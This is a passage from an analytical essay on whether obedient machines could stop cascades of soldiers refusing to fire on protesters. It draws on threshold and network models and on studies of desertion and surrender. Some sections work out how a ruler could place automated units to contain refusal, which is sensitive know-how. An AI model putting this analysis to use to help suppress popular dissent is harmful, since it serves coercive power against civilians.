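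### Committed groups that defend a convention

Some of the same models can include a committed group on the side of obedience. In Galam and Jacobs' model, obedience normally survives if at least half the force starts out obeying. If 10% of the force are machines that always obey, their formula lowers that threshold to about 44%. If more than 17% are machines, refusal always dies out in the model.

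This assumes that no human company is as committed to refusing as the machines are to obeying. If 15% of the force always obeys and another 15% always refuses, the dividing line returns to 50%. If the permanent refusers reach about 20.5%, they win from any starting point. Without machines they would have needed 17%, so a machine share of 15% raises the required share of permanent refusers by only three or four percentage points.

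Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of opinions on social networks*, reached a similar result with the speaker-and-listener model. In a simulated network of 200 people, 10% were committed to the majority opinion. A rival committed group of 10% had still not won over the network after 2,500 time steps, but one of 12.5% did so within 250. As the defending group grows, challengers need to outnumber it by a smaller margin, which reaches zero when each group makes up about 16% of the network. If either group is larger than that, there is no tipping point, and support shifts gradually with the size of the two groups.

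The voter model is more favourable to the defenders. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007) found that a small number of zealots on each side is enough to prevent a consensus from ever forming. On average, the other voters split in the same ratio as the zealots. With 100 loyal machines and 25 companies that will never return to duty, about 20% of the remaining companies would be refusing at any time. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, also emphasises that a few zealots can prevent a robust majority. But a ruler needs more than a lack of consensus, because an army in which half the companies refuse may be useless for clearing a capital.

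All these defensive results probably overstate the machines' effect, because the models let people switch back and forth freely. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues say that their model suits opinions that people can change easily. Singh, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2018), in *Threshold-limited spreading in social networks with multiple initiators*, draw the same contrast with threshold models, where a person who has acted cannot go back. Refusing an order to shoot carries serious risks, and officers who have refused may expect a court martial if they return to duty, so they have good reason to hold out however many machines are still obeying. The same risks discourage companies from refusing in the first place, which these models also leave out.

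### Whether people treat machines as peers

In Centola and colleagues' experiment, players could not tell whether their partner in a round was a confederate or an ordinary participant, according to the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). Soldiers would easily recognize a robot in the street. The experiment did not test whether the confederates would have been as influential if everyone had known they were machines.

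Vollmer and colleagues tested the related question of whether people conform to a group of robots in *Children conform, adults resist* (2018). Participants compared the lengths of lines after several small humanoid robots had all given the same answer, which was sometimes plainly wrong. Adults tended to go along with a group of people but not with the robots, while children aged seven to nine did go along with the robots. Soldiers are adults, so the experiment is evidence against the idea that they would count machines as loyal comrades. But the robots had no power over the participants, who had nothing at stake except embarrassment. Soldiers may still pay close attention to armed robots.

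People respond to machines when their own success depends on what the machines do. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017), Shirado and Christakis placed three software bots in networks of people who each had to pick a colour different from their neighbours' colours. Bots that behaved slightly randomly and occupied central positions helped the groups finish much faster. The players did not have to regard a bot as a comrade for this to work, since a clash of colours was a problem whoever caused it. A captain deciding whether the ruler can still win is in a somewhat similar position, since machines can affect the outcome whether or not he regards them as comrades.

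Committed minorities can also overturn conventions among machines. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a naming game much like Centola and colleagues'. Most of the populations contained 24 copies of one model. The committed share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name was the established convention. Llama 3.1 70B abandoned one convention without any committed agents.

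No people took part, so the experiment cannot show how soldiers would respond to machines. It is more relevant to the assumption that machines always obey. If a ruler's machines ran on language models that took cues from one another, a few hacked units might set off a cascade of defections among the rest. However, the four models tested date from 2024 or earlier and were choosing letters of the alphabet. A ruler could also avoid the problem by preventing the machines from influencing one another's orders.

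### Evidence, prospects and threats

An obedient machine could affect a captain's decision in at least three ways, and the whole-force count runs them together.

A machine's obedience might be evidence that other soldiers are loyal. Suppose a captain thinks the army is equally likely to be firm, with each company 90% likely to obey, or wavering, with each 50% likely to obey. If three human companies independently carry out their orders, the captain should now be about 85% confident that the army is firm. If three machine companies that cannot refuse do the same, the captain's confidence should stay at 50%. If one crew operates all three and could have refused, their obedience is about as much evidence as one human company's, and the captain's confidence should rise to about 64%.

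Autonomous machines, then, should count for almost nothing as evidence of loyalty. They might even count against the ruler. A captain who sees machines going in first may suspect that the ruler did not trust the human companies to obey. And if the machines have replaced companies that would have obeyed, the other captains lose the reassurance of seeing those companies obey.

The machines might also be a sign that the ruler will win. A captain who wants to end up on the winning side cares about what the ruler's forces can do, so it does not matter here that the machines have no choice. A machine company that could hold the palace against a crowd might count for more than one human company, while one that breaks down at the first barricade might be worse than having none. If the machines could keep the ruler in power on their own, the captain would expect the ruler to survive even after every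 human company had refused. The whole-force count is most plausible here, but it should weight the machines by their strength rather than their number.

Finally, machines can threaten anyone who defects, and this deters even captains who pay no attention to the count. Suppose ten machine companies can each disarm one rebellious company a day. The first ten companies to refuse can all expect to lose their weapons that day, but once 40 have refused, each has only a one in four chance of losing them. Like replacing the early movers, the threat would therefore make a cascade harder to start but do less to stop one that had already spread. In the second table above, by contrast, the cascade starts normally and then runs out of companies willing to join.

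These effects are hard to separate in past uprisings because human loyalist forces produced all of them at once. When a palace guard stayed at its post, its members had chosen to stay, their presence made the ruler more likely to survive, and they could shoot deserters.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

*Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* describes an online game that researchers could adapt. In the game, 148 people played in 20 small groups. Each round, they chose between two strategies after seeing what proportion of the rest of their group had chosen each one, but not who had chosen which. In a new version, players could choose to obey or refuse a ruler's order, and two members of each group of ten could be programs that always obeyed. Researchers could measure thresholds as Lazzaro and colleagues did with the urns,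 by asking people what they would choose at every possible number of refusals.

To measure how much participants treat the machines' choices as evidence, the experimenter would make sure that the programs' choices did not affect anyone's earnings. Some groups would learn that two of their ten members were programs that could not refuse, while others would believe that all ten were people. If thresholds were the same in both kinds of group, participants would be treating machines as peers. If the groups that knew about the programs behaved like groups of eight people, they would be counting only the humans.

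One version of the experiment would test whether machines matter as a sign of who will win. The programs would count towards the number of obedient members the ruler needed to survive, and refusers would earn money only if the ruler fell. A second version would test whether machines matter as a threat. The programs would not count towards the ruler's survival but could fine up to two refusers in each round. Varying the number of programs in each version would show how much weight participants gave to the sign and to the threat.

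As with the urns, the size of any effect would not carry over to soldiers. Serving or former officers would be better participants than students, since they have some idea of what refusing an order involves. Comparing the versions would be more informative than the numbers in any one of them. If thresholds moved only when the programs could fine people, the whole-force count would poorly describe how soldiers decide. A ruler would then gain more from stationing a few machines next to the least reliable barracks than from adding many more to the total.

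## Where in the chain of communication the machines stand

The calculations so far assumed that every captain knows how many companies have refused across the whole army. In an uprising, most captains would know much less, and might act on what they heard from a few friends and nearby garrisons. A few machines could then stop a cascade if they stood in the chain of communication between the units that have refused and the units that would have copied them.

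### A line of garrisons

Suppose 100 garrisons stand along a road, and each watches the two nearest garrisons on each side. Garrisons 1 and 2 refuse to send troops against a crowd. Each of the remaining garrisons will refuse once two of those it watches have refused. Garrison 3 sees 1 and 2 refuse, so it refuses too. Garrison 4 then sees 2 and 3 refusing and does the same, and the cascade continues to the end of the road.

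If the ruler automates garrison 10, refusal reaches garrison 9 as before. But garrison 11 watches 9, 10, 12 and 13, and only 9 has refused, so garrison 11 obeys, and so does every garrison beyond it. Automating 1% of the force keeps 90 human garrisons obedient.

If one refusal in four is enough to make a garrison refuse, garrison 11 follows garrison 9 and the machines make no difference. The ruler then has to automate two adjacent garrisons, such as 10 and 11, so that garrison 12 sees no refusals. Putting a human garrison between the two would not work, because it would refuse and pass the refusal on.

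Even random placement of the machines works well on a road if a garrison needs two refusals before it refuses too. With ten of the other 98 garrisons automated at random, the cascade stops after an average of ten refusals. If a garrison needs only one, the cascade stops only where two machine garrisons are neighbours. In 36% of random placements, no two are neighbours and every human garrison refuses.

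For most thresholds, this works even if captains don't regard the machines as loyal comrades. One of garrison 11's three human contacts has refused, which is less than half even if the garrison ignores the machines. Ignoring them would change its decision only if its threshold were between a quarter and a third. At a threshold of 30%, for example, it would refuse if it left the machines out and obey if it included them.

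A single machine garrison may not stop a cascade, however. Garrison 11 already sees one refusal, so if garrison 12 or 13 refuses for a reason of its own, 11 joins and the cascade continues along the road. Automating garrison 11 as well prevents this.

### When a group is closed to refusal from outside

The economist Stephen Morris found the general rule in *Contagion* (2000). If each unit refuses when at least a share q of its contacts has, refusal cannot spread into a group whose members each have more than 1 − q of their contacts inside the group. Even if everyone outside refuses, each member sees less than q of its contacts refusing, so no member is the first to refuse. Morris also proved that in an infinite population with no large group of this kind, some small starting group can spread its behaviour to everyone.

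On the road, q is one half, so a stretch of garrisons keeps refusal out only if each human garrison has more than half of its contacts inside the stretch. In the stretch from garrison 10 onwards, refusal can enter if garrison 10 is human, because only two of its four contacts are inside. If machines hold garrison 10, the first human garrison is number 11, which has three of its four contacts inside, so refusal can't enter. If q is a quarter, every human garrison needs all four contacts inside, so machines have to hold the first two garrisons.

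Refusal that spreads along roads, from one garrison to its neighbours, is unusually easy to block. Suppose the 100 garrisons form a square of ten rows, each garrison watches up to eight neighbours, and the whole bottom row refuses. If a garrison refuses after seeing one neighbour refuse, the ruler has to automate an entire row of ten to stop the cascade. If it takes two refusals, six well-placed machine garrisons in one row are enough, and if it takes three refusals, only three machine garrisons are needed. If it takes four, refusal never leaves the bottom row, even without machines.

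The way an army organises its contacts may already protect it from the spread of refusal. In one of Morris's examples, members of a region all watch one another and one member of each neighbouring region. If the regions are regiments of nine companies, each company has ten contacts. Refusal can spread along a chain of such regiments only if companies follow when a tenth of their contacts refuse. Morris gets a similar result for a hierarchy. If every officer watches one superior and four subordinates, a small group's refusal can spread throughout only if officers follow when a fifth of their contacts refuse. But Morris gives superiors and subordinates equal influence, which poorly describes an army in which whole divisions can follow a general who refuses.

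Several refusals in different places are harder to contain. Morris cites work suggesting that on a grid where everyone watches four neighbours, behaviour can spread at thresholds of up to a half if the first movers are scattered at random, compared with a quarter otherwise. A ruler who has placed machines around one unreliable garrison would gain little if a massacre led garrisons all over the country to refuse.

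### Random contacts and wide bridges

In 2002 the sociologist Duncan Watts studied networks in which people's contacts are chosen at random, regardless of geography or organization. Watts and Dodds explain the result in *Threshold Models of Social Influence* (2009). A single refusal spreads at first only through units that will follow one contact. If units refuse once 18% of their contacts have refused, only those with five contacts or fewer will do this, because one refusal among six is only 17%. A large cascade can happen only if enough of these vulnerable units form a connected cluster across the network. If units have too few contacts, the network breaks into small pieces, and if they have too many, one refusal is too small a share to meet the threshold. At this threshold, large cascades are possible when units have between about one and just under six contacts on average.

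Such a network has no single route that machines could block, so stopping a cascade can take far more of them, as Ruan and colleagues showed with their formula for immune people.

Watts and Dodds simulated 10,000 people in groups of ten and found that this grouping allowed cascades in networks too dense for them when contacts were random. Starting a cascade with a close-knit group worked better than starting with ten scattered people, because the group's members kept one another active. A battalion that refuses together may therefore be more dangerous than the same number of companies refusing in different cities. Singh and colleagues ran simulations on a real friendship network of 921 high-school students. In some runs, the cascade swept through one of the school's two communities while the other held out, and only later spread to both.

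A few links between distant groups may not be enough to defeat the ruler's barrier. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, studied behaviour that people adopt only after several of their contacts have, such as joining a high-risk social movement. They showed that as the number of contacts needed rises, long-distance ties can hinder the spread, which depends mainly on how many ties connect the groups (the width of the bridge between them).

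Suppose machines hold garrisons 10 and 11 on the road. If hearing of one refusal is enough to make a garrison refuse, a single friendship between officers in garrisons 5 and 50 carries the cascade past the machines. If garrisons need to hear of two refusals, garrison 50 has to be in touch with two that have refused. Even then the cascade stalls, because the garrisons around 50 see only one refusal. Restarting it takes a third link, between garrison 51 and a garrison that refused before garrison 50 did.

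This assumes that nobody acts early. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that long ties do speed the spread of a behaviour when people sometimes adopt it before enough of their contacts have. Some captains would surely act early, so the ruler could not rely on the missing third link for long.

### When everyone follows the same broadcast

If every garrison on the road instead learns the national total from the same broadcast, moving the machines from garrison 10 to garrison 90 changes nothing, and only their number can matter, as in the fully mixed calculations.

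The broadcast can help the cascade or prevent it, depending on whether garrisons wait for a fixed number of refusals or a fixed share. On the road, each garrison watched four others, so "two refusals" and "half of my contacts" meant the same thing. With a broadcast, every garrison hears of the first two refusals at once. If two are enough, and one garrison is automated, the other 97 refuse together. If garrisons wait for half of those they know about, two refusals out of 100 persuade nobody. A cascade that would have run the length of the road never starts, because everyone can see how many others are still obeying.

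### Clusters that differ in their willingness to refuse

Morris gave every unit the same threshold. *Robust Action Clusters and Cascades in Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneous Action Thresholds* (Munif, Couthures and colleagues, 2026) lets thresholds differ and lets people give more weight to some contacts than to others. In this model, a group keeps up an action regardless of what outsiders do if and only if each member gives the group enough weight for their own threshold. An outsider who gives the group more weight than their own threshold requires will eventually adopt its action and then help bring in the next outsider.

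A ruler who knew the weights could in principle start with the machines and work out which human companies were certain to obey. But the answer would depend on how much weight captains gave to machines, and many might give them none. In this model, as in the models of committed minorities, people can return freely to their earlier behaviour.

Averages can mislead in networks too. In one of the paper's examples, a group of four got the other seven members of a network to adopt its action within 30 steps. When everyone had the average thresholds instead, none of the seven did.

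Another example has 2,500 agents on a grid and three possible actions. The middle action could stand for staying in barracks, between firing on the crowd and changing sides. Everyone's action eventually stopped changing, but only 701 agents, all of whom had chosen the middle action, belonged to groups that would have kept theirs whatever outsiders did. The others held steady only because of what their neighbours were doing. A ruler who saw only which garrisons were quiet could not tell which ones would stay quiet if their neighbours acted differently.

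Zhong and Leonard (2019), in *A Continuous Threshold Model of Cascade Dynamics*, connected three clusters in a chain, with a low threshold at one end, a threshold of 50% in the middle and a high threshold at the other end. As members became more sensitive to one another, activity sometimes grew gradually and sometimes jumped. In a population of 100, a jump was possible only if each end cluster had at least 27 members and their thresholds were far enough apart. This suggests that a ruler might avoid a sudden collapse by automating only part of a large disaffected cluster. It is only a hint, because the model keeps the two end clusters equal in size and assumes that everyone can be influenced.

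### How news reaches soldiers

The model that applies depends on where soldiers get their news. Television comes closest to the broadcast model, so machines on the road between two garrisons would not affect what either garrison learned from it. A soldier's call home is a long tie. He can learn from one call that a distant regiment has refused, but a captain who needs to know that several trusted colleagues have refused may not act on that news.

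Officers' networks are probably the most dangerous for the ruler. *Complex contagions* (2022) reports that strong ties naturally form wide bridges because they cluster together, and that social media can create such bridges over long distances. A messaging group of former academy classmates could let captains in a dozen garrisons see the same three refusals within minutes. *Egypt's media ecology in a time of revolution* describes social media as extending the face-to-face grapevine to people in different places, though it is about the Egyptian public, not the army.

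Placing machines along roads would not interrupt a messaging group, but replacing its officers with machines might, because machines have no ties to former classmates. Automating supply convoys could have a similar effect, because drivers carry news between barracks. A ruler might therefore weaken a cascade with unarmed trucks that never come near a crowd. Supply runs were most of what ground robots did in Ukraine in 2026.

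### What happened when Egypt cut the phones

An easier way to break these links is to switch off the network. Egypt's government tried this early on 28 January 2011, after three days of protest, by shutting down the internet and mobile phones nationwide. Hassanpour (2017), in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, argues that the shutdown backfired. Until then the protests in Cairo had stayed in and around Tahrir Square, but that day they broke out all over the city. By 6 p.m. they had overwhelmed the police, and the government called in the army, which stayed practically neutral until President Mubarak fell on 11 February.

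In an earlier paper quoted by Poynter (2011), Hassanpour gave three reasons: the shutdown drew in people who had taken no interest in the unrest, forced people to meet face to face, and decentralised the rebellion. The opening chapter of his book, *Mobilization from the Margins*, adds a network explanation. Extra links to a mostly cautious population tend to reinforce its caution, so cutting them can free small groups of radicals to act. In the chapter's experiments, total participation and total inaction were both more common when the first risk-takers were at the edge of the network than at its centre.

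Egypt is weaker evidence than it first appears, partly because of the timing. 28 January was a Friday, when people gather at mosques all over Cairo, and protesters had already planned a major demonstration for that day after the success of the first one on 25 January. The crowds would probably have grown and spread to some extent even with the phones working. The police also lost control because there were too many protests, which is different from one squad copying another's refusal.

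The network explanation could still apply to soldiers. Suppose a captain will refuse orders once half of the captains he is in contact with have refused. He has four contacts nearby, two of whom have refused, and 16 elsewhere, all of whom are obeying. While the phones work, he sees 10% refusing. If the phones are shut off, he sees only the four nearby, half of whom are refusing, and he joins them. If the refusals were far away and his neighbours were obeying, the same shutdown would keep him loyal.

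A shutdown would also make the position of the machines matter more. Without television and messaging groups, captains would again rely on watching their neighbours, and a few machines between garrisons might again contain refusal. But refusal could spread faster than before inside the area the machines closed off.

Phone records from an army that had split would help show which effect is stronger. They would show what share of a company's contacts were inside its own regiment, how many ties linked it to other regiments and, combined with the time of each refusal, how many of its contacts had refused before it did. Researchers would also need to know what was on television and when, and where the crowd was, since companies along a road may refuse one after another because the crowd is moving down it. If companies with no contacts in common refused within minutes of the same broadcast, placing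 the machines differently would probably not have stopped them.

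## How strong the evidence is that desertion spreads

Soldiers who desert in the same week may be copying one another, or they may all be reacting to the same news, such as a defeat or a massacre. The difference matters to a ruler who is buying machines to replace soldiers. If soldiers copy one another, a machine company that stays at its post interrupts the spread and may keep many human companies in line, but if they are all reacting to the same news, replacing a tenth of the army keeps only that tenth obedient.

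### Why clusters of desertions prove so little

Suppose two companies never influence each other, and news of a massacre reaches both on one day in ten. Each company has a 40% chance of refusing orders on those days and a 2% chance on other days. The second company will refuse on about 28% of the days when the first refuses, but on only 4% of the days when the first obeys. A historian with no record of the massacres would conclude that refusal spread easily between companies.

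Knowing the dates of the massacres would solve the problem in this example, but real soldiers share many things that no archive fully records, such as rumours, hunger and bad officers. They may also come from the same area. McLauchlin (2011), in *Can You Home Again*, studied desertion by looking at who controls the areas behind the lines, including soldiers' hometowns. If a government loses a valley to the rebels, men from that valley might leave a dozen companies in the same week without consulting anyone.

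A convincing study needs something that changes what soldiers know about their comrades without giving them any other new reason to leave, and chance occasionally provides it. In the First World War, British courts martial sentenced more than 3,000 soldiers to death, but commanders confirmed only about 12% of the sentences. Chen (2012), in *The Deterrent Effect of the Death Penalty*, found that the choice of whom to execute looked close to random. This allowed a comparison of what happened in the same division after an execution and after a reprieve. Trench conditions could not explain a difference, because they did not affect who was reprieved.

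Chen measured how long after an execution the next soldier in the division went absent. He found only limited evidence that executing deserters deterred others. Executing men for other offences, or executing Irish soldiers for any offence, led to more absences, especially among the Irish. Soldiers evidently responded to the fate of men they served with, but they were responding to news from the high command, so the study can't show whether one desertion leads to another.

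Randomly assigning soldiers to units also avoids the problem. Murphy (2019), in *Does Increased Exposure to Peers with Adverse Characteristics Reduce Workplace Performance*, studied a period when the US Army admitted many recruits with criminal convictions. Soldiers randomly placed with more of these recruits were more likely to commit major misconduct. Because the soldiers had not chosen their comrades, this is good evidence that soldiers affect one another's conduct. It is weaker evidence for a cascade, in which soldiers respond to their comrades' recent actions and not just their character.

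### Surrender in wars between states

No study of desertion seems to have used chance in this way to test whether one unit's departure causes the next. The largest quantitative test concerns surrender in battle. *Until the Bitter End* (Lehmann and Zhukov, 2017) uses data on 597 battles from 82 conflicts between 1939 and 2011, covering 83% of the interstate wars in that period. A later version, published in *International Organization* in 2018, makes the same central claim, that surrender is contagious from one battle to another.

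Their theory closely resembles the threshold model. A soldier wants to fight if enough comrades will fight too, but would rather give up than fight alone. Let p be the soldier's estimate of the chance that the unit will hold together, and let c, between 0 and 1, be the downside of fighting relative to giving up. In their simplified payoffs, fighting is worth 1 − c if the unit holds and −c if it breaks, while giving up is worth 0. On average, fighting is worth p − c, so the soldier fights if p is greater than c. News that others have surrendered lowers p. Severe punishment for surrender lowers c, and an enemy who treats prisoners well raises it.

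The theory also implies that some news of desertion can strengthen an army. Soldiers who hear that an unknown number of men left, and that the army held anyway, have reason to think it is tougher than they supposed, so they become less likely to leave. A ruler who survives a first wave of refusals might benefit from this, but perhaps less if the army held because of its machines. The soldiers would learn that the ruler could survive some refusals, but little about how determined the other human companies were.

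To test the theory, Lehmann and Zhukov counted the soldiers who surrendered in each battle and compared the number with earlier surrenders in the same war. One version gave more weight to recent battles, and another to nearby ones. They controlled for fixed differences between armies, wars and seasons. The table gives their estimates of how much surrender in a battle rises, in standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, when earlier surrender rises by one standard deviation.

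| Earlier surrenders by | Weighting | Basic model | With battle size, relative power and other controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same army | Recent battles | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| The same army | Nearby battles | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.13 |
| Other armies fighting the same opponent | Recent battles | 0.24 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Other armies fighting the same opponent | Nearby battles | 0.19 | 0.08 to 0.10 |

To illustrate the largest of these effects, they simulated an average summer battle for the Soviet army in the Second World War. Raising the number of recent Soviet prisoners from zero to 300,000, roughly the number lost at Smolensk in 1941, increased the expected number of surrenders from about 69,000 to 297,000. This is a large effect, but it follows a catastrophic loss and gives little idea of what one company's surrender would do.

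Officers seem to have played a part in the spread of surrender. More soldiers surrendered after generals or admirals in their own army had recently done so, and commanders were more likely to surrender if other commanders had. Lehmann and Zhukov explain the first result by arguing that nobody takes threats of punishment seriously from leaders who have themselves surrendered. These results fit the view that rank matters, but they also suggest that commanders respond to one another much as their troops do.

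Surrender in an army spread mainly when the opponent had ratified the Geneva Conventions, which set out how to treat prisoners. In the roughly 30% of cases where the opponent had not ratified them, earlier surrenders by the same army did not discernibly lead to more. Soldiers may follow others in surrendering only if they believe they will be safe afterward. In a domestic conflict, refusal to obey orders might likewise spread more easily if the opposition promised not to prosecute soldiers who refused, though nobody has tested this.

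### Copying, or simply losing

Lehmann and Zhukov considered ten other explanations for surrender. Attackers surrendered much less than defenders. But national power, conscription and type of government explained almost none of the variation between battles once Lehmann and Zhukov accounted for battle-level factors such as past surrender and battle size. They could not measure discipline or ideology directly, so they relied on controls for fixed differences between armies and wars. Those controls would miss a collapse in an army's discipline halfway through a war.

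The most serious rival explanation is that soldiers surrender because they are losing. Japan's war with the United States shows how hard this is to rule out. Early in the war, Japan inflicted heavy losses relative to its own, and few of its soldiers surrendered. Surrenders rose from late 1943, when the ratio of losses turned against Japan, but they could have risen even if no soldier had heard of another's surrender.

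Lehmann and Zhukov tested whether soldiers respond to the precedent of earlier surrenders or to danger by replacing past surrenders in their model with past casualties, and then with the ratio of enemy losses to friendly losses. Neither measure clearly predicted surrender, so they concluded that soldiers respond to precedent rather than danger. The test is less decisive than they suggest. It used 371 observations, compared with 844 in the basic model. The estimate for an army's own loss ratio was 0.10, with an uncertainty range from −0.03 to 0.22, which includes effects as large as most of those in the table. Including past surrenders alongside each of these measures would have been a better test of whether past surrenders still mattered among armies that were losing equally badly.

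Lehmann and Zhukov's weighting of earlier battles is another reason for caution. Their best-fitting version gave old battles nearly as much weight as recent ones, which made it close to a running total of past surrenders. Such a total climbs throughout a war, and in a losing war so do the reasons to surrender, so the two would rise together even if no soldiers copied others. The association held when they gave recent battles much more weight, but it was smaller. Prisoner numbers were also missing for just over half of their 1,720 observations.

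These results are still the best quantitative evidence that surrender spreads between units in different places. Applying them to troops facing a crowd in a capital requires several further assumptions. A soldier who surrenders escapes both the fighting and the officers who might punish him. A company that refuses to fire on unarmed protesters was in little danger from them, and it remains within reach of the ruler's other forces. Fear of punishment should therefore deter refusal at home more than surrender in war. On the other hand, companies in one city can learn of each other's choices within minutes, while the soldiers in this study were learning from earlier battles, often far away.

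### Syrian soldiers who left one at a time

The Syrian civil war is closer to the case of a ruler facing an uprising, because it began in 2011 with the army's crackdown on peaceful protests. Ohl, Albrecht and Koehler (2015), in *For Money or Liberty*, interviewed about 90 former members of the Syrian military in 2014 and 2015. Most had deserted between late 2011 and early 2013.

By one estimate that Ohl and colleagues cite, up to 100,000 soldiers had deserted from the Syrian army by July 2014. Desertions and combat deaths together cut the army from 295,000 active personnel in the spring of 2011 to 120,000 three years later. Desertion on this scale should have produced a cascade if any would, yet the army kept its chain of command and went on fighting until it collapsed in 2024. It held out partly because the government turned to shelling, air strikes, militias and the Lebanese group Hezbollah,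 all of which reduced its need for ordinary infantry.

Soldiers mostly deserted alone, and Ohl and colleagues note the absence of mutinies. One deserter told fifteen fellow soldiers of his plan, but only one joined him. The others said it was too dangerous or that they expected to be discharged soon. Ohl and colleagues describe such experiences as the rule. Nearly 80% of the people they interviewed had not trusted their immediate superior even in March 2011, and the government paid cash for information about potential deserters. Mistrust also grew between soldiers of different religious groups, which made it harder to plan together.

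If every deserter had told fifteen comrades and taken one along, each desertion would have led to one more, which is the border between a chain that dies out and one that keeps going. One man's story cannot establish an average, and few soldiers would have dared to tell fifteen people. But it shows how a unit full of sympathetic men could lose them slowly over two years instead of all in one afternoon.

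*From disaffection to desertion* (Koehler 2016), which draws on fieldwork about Syria, describes desertion as coordinated action between a soldier and the people closest to him. Soldiers already had opinions about whether leaving was worth the risk, and these people persuaded them to act. Whether a soldier deserted depended on what his friends said and whether he could make sense of what he heard, not just on having close friends or hearing the news.

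The idea that desertion spreads by persuasion is easier to reconcile with soldiers leaving alone if some of the people persuading them were outside the army. One conscript in the 2015 interviews phoned a cousin in the rebel Free Syrian Army, who told him that friends could help him in Hama. He then paid his officer 50,000 Syrian pounds to send him there. His unit had very little to do with it, and putting machines beside his company would not have prevented the phone call. If desertion spread through relatives in this way, the army would see what looked like a series of unconnected losses.

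*Going on the run* (Koehler 2018) compares possible causes of desertion using interviews with deserters in Turkey, Jordan and Lebanon. Moral objections built up as soldiers took part in the war, but fear for their own safety was the more effective trigger. Opportunities created by the fighting and the existence of places to escape to did not explain their decisions. Fear is ambiguous evidence of contagion. A soldier may be afraid because so many comrades have left that the unit can no longer defend itself, which is a form of contagion, or for a reason unrelated to other desertions, such as the enemy starting to shell the base.

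All these studies have a selection problem, because the researchers interviewed people who had left. Suppose 70% of deserters say that a close friend encouraged them to go. This would be strong evidence if only 20% of the soldiers who stayed had such a friend, but no evidence if 70% of them did. The deserters who reached Jordan or Turkey were also the ones whose plans worked. By April 2011 the government was already executing soldiers who avoided taking part in the crackdown, so men who tried to leave in large groups may have been less likely to survive to be interviewed. That could make solitary desertion look more typical than it was, although a large successful mutiny would have been hard to hide.

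### Who serves beside whom

Old personnel files let researchers compare soldiers who deserted with those who stayed, which interviews with deserters do not. Theodore McLauchlin's book *Desertion* (2020) uses data on soldiers and officers from the Spanish Civil War of 1936 to 1939 to test a theory about trust. According to Worsnop's (2021) review of the book, the theory is that fighters stay if they believe that the people around them want to fight too. They judge this by signs that are hard to fake, such as having volunteered, belonged to a political movement before the war or put up with hard training.

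The Republican side introduced conscription in 1937. According to Worsnop, McLauchlin found that conscripts in mostly volunteer units deserted less readily than volunteers in mostly conscript units. If desertion depended only on a soldier's own commitment, volunteers should have been less likely to desert wherever they served.

Friendship alone did not have this effect. Friends can help each other to stay or to leave, depending on which they both want. This may explain why studies of the American Civil War disagree. In *Cowards and Heroes*, Costa and Kahn (2001) found that Union soldiers were less likely to desert from companies whose members had similar backgrounds, but they cite work by Bearman on men from North Carolina, where local similarity went with high desertion. Neighbours who had lost interest in the Confederate cause would have been well placed to go home together.

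Worsnop raises the obvious objection that committed people choose each other's company. When the Republican militias became regular units, many fighters took the chance to leave. Those who stayed may have been loyal because they trusted one another, or simply because the less committed had left. Abramson and Qiu (2023) found that Communist Party members in the British Battalion, a unit of foreign volunteers in the same war, deserted less and died more often than their comrades, so commitment mattered even within one battalion. Commitment does not explain why McLauchlin's volunteers were more likely to desert when they served among conscripts, but worse food or officers in the conscript units might.

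Trust also affects how soldiers respond to threats. According to a book note from the peace research institute PRIO, McLauchlin argues that threatening soldiers who have tried to desert can deter them, while threatening those who haven't is likely to provoke desertion. A ruler who stationed armed machines outside every barracks would be threatening soldiers who hadn't tried to desert. Machines that disarmed only companies that had refused might cause less resentment, in line with what Chen found about executions.

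Costa and Kahn's data help estimate how much desertion shared events can cause without soldiers copying one another. The two researchers followed 31,854 men in 303 Union companies of about 100 men each. Each additional percentage point of a company that died raised its desertion rate by nearly 4%, so ten more points would raise it by about 44%. Winning all major battles in a half-year instead of none lowered the rate by 39%. Defeat at Fredericksburg in December 1862 came during a period of high desertion across the army, and morale recovered after the victories of July 1863. News like this reached every company, so some waves of desertion would have occurred even if no soldier had known that another had left.

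An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of a company's occupations also raised its desertion rate by about 25%. In their later book, *Heroes and Cowards*, Costa and Kahn calculated that group loyalty did twice as much as ideology to prevent desertion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA researchers study social forces shaping human behavior during war*. But in the 2001 paper they said they had not tried to identify whether a soldier's behaviour depended on what the rest of his company did.

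The Union army as a whole is a reason to doubt that desertion is always highly contagious. About 200,000 men deserted, and the army caught only 80,000 and executed 147 of them. More than 90% of soldiers stayed, although they could see that deserters usually got away with it. One explanation is that they feared how people at home would treat them. Companies were full of neighbours who wrote letters about one another, and a deserter might never be able to live in his town again. This fear would probably be much weaker among soldiers who refused to fire on a popular uprising, because they might return home as heroes.

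### Units, friends and news

This evidence makes it likely that soldiers' decisions to leave depend on what they believe their comrades will do. The evidence that one unit's defection directly causes the next is much weaker. Lehmann and Zhukov come closest to showing this, but they could not fully separate it from the effects of losing a war. The Syrian army also lost soldiers for years without its units turning one after another. None of these studies measured refusals by police or soldiers facing a crowd. Such refusals might spread faster, and the main evidence for this is the garrisons that changed sides within days.

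How desertion spreads matters as much as how strongly it spreads, because machines would interfere with each route differently. If refusal passes between neighbouring companies, a machine company can block it, as in the example of the garrisons along a road. A small automated share could have the most effect on this route, but this route also has the least direct evidence. The studies of surrender measured whole battles, and those of desertion mostly measured individuals. Nobody seems to have recorded which companies knew about which refusals.

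When friends and relatives persuade soldiers to desert, automation limits desertion mainly by leaving fewer soldiers to persuade. A captain whose two closest colleagues have lost their commands to robots can no longer watch what they do with their companies, but he can still telephone them, and they may now be less careful about what they say. Automation would also not have made it harder for the Syrian conscript to reach his cousin.

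Machines don't stop news of a defeat or a massacre from spreading, though they may make a massacre less likely. If the machines do kill two hundred people, every company may hear of it the same evening. Many troops would then refuse orders because of the same event, and the machines' obedience would help the ruler only if they were strong enough to cope without the human troops.

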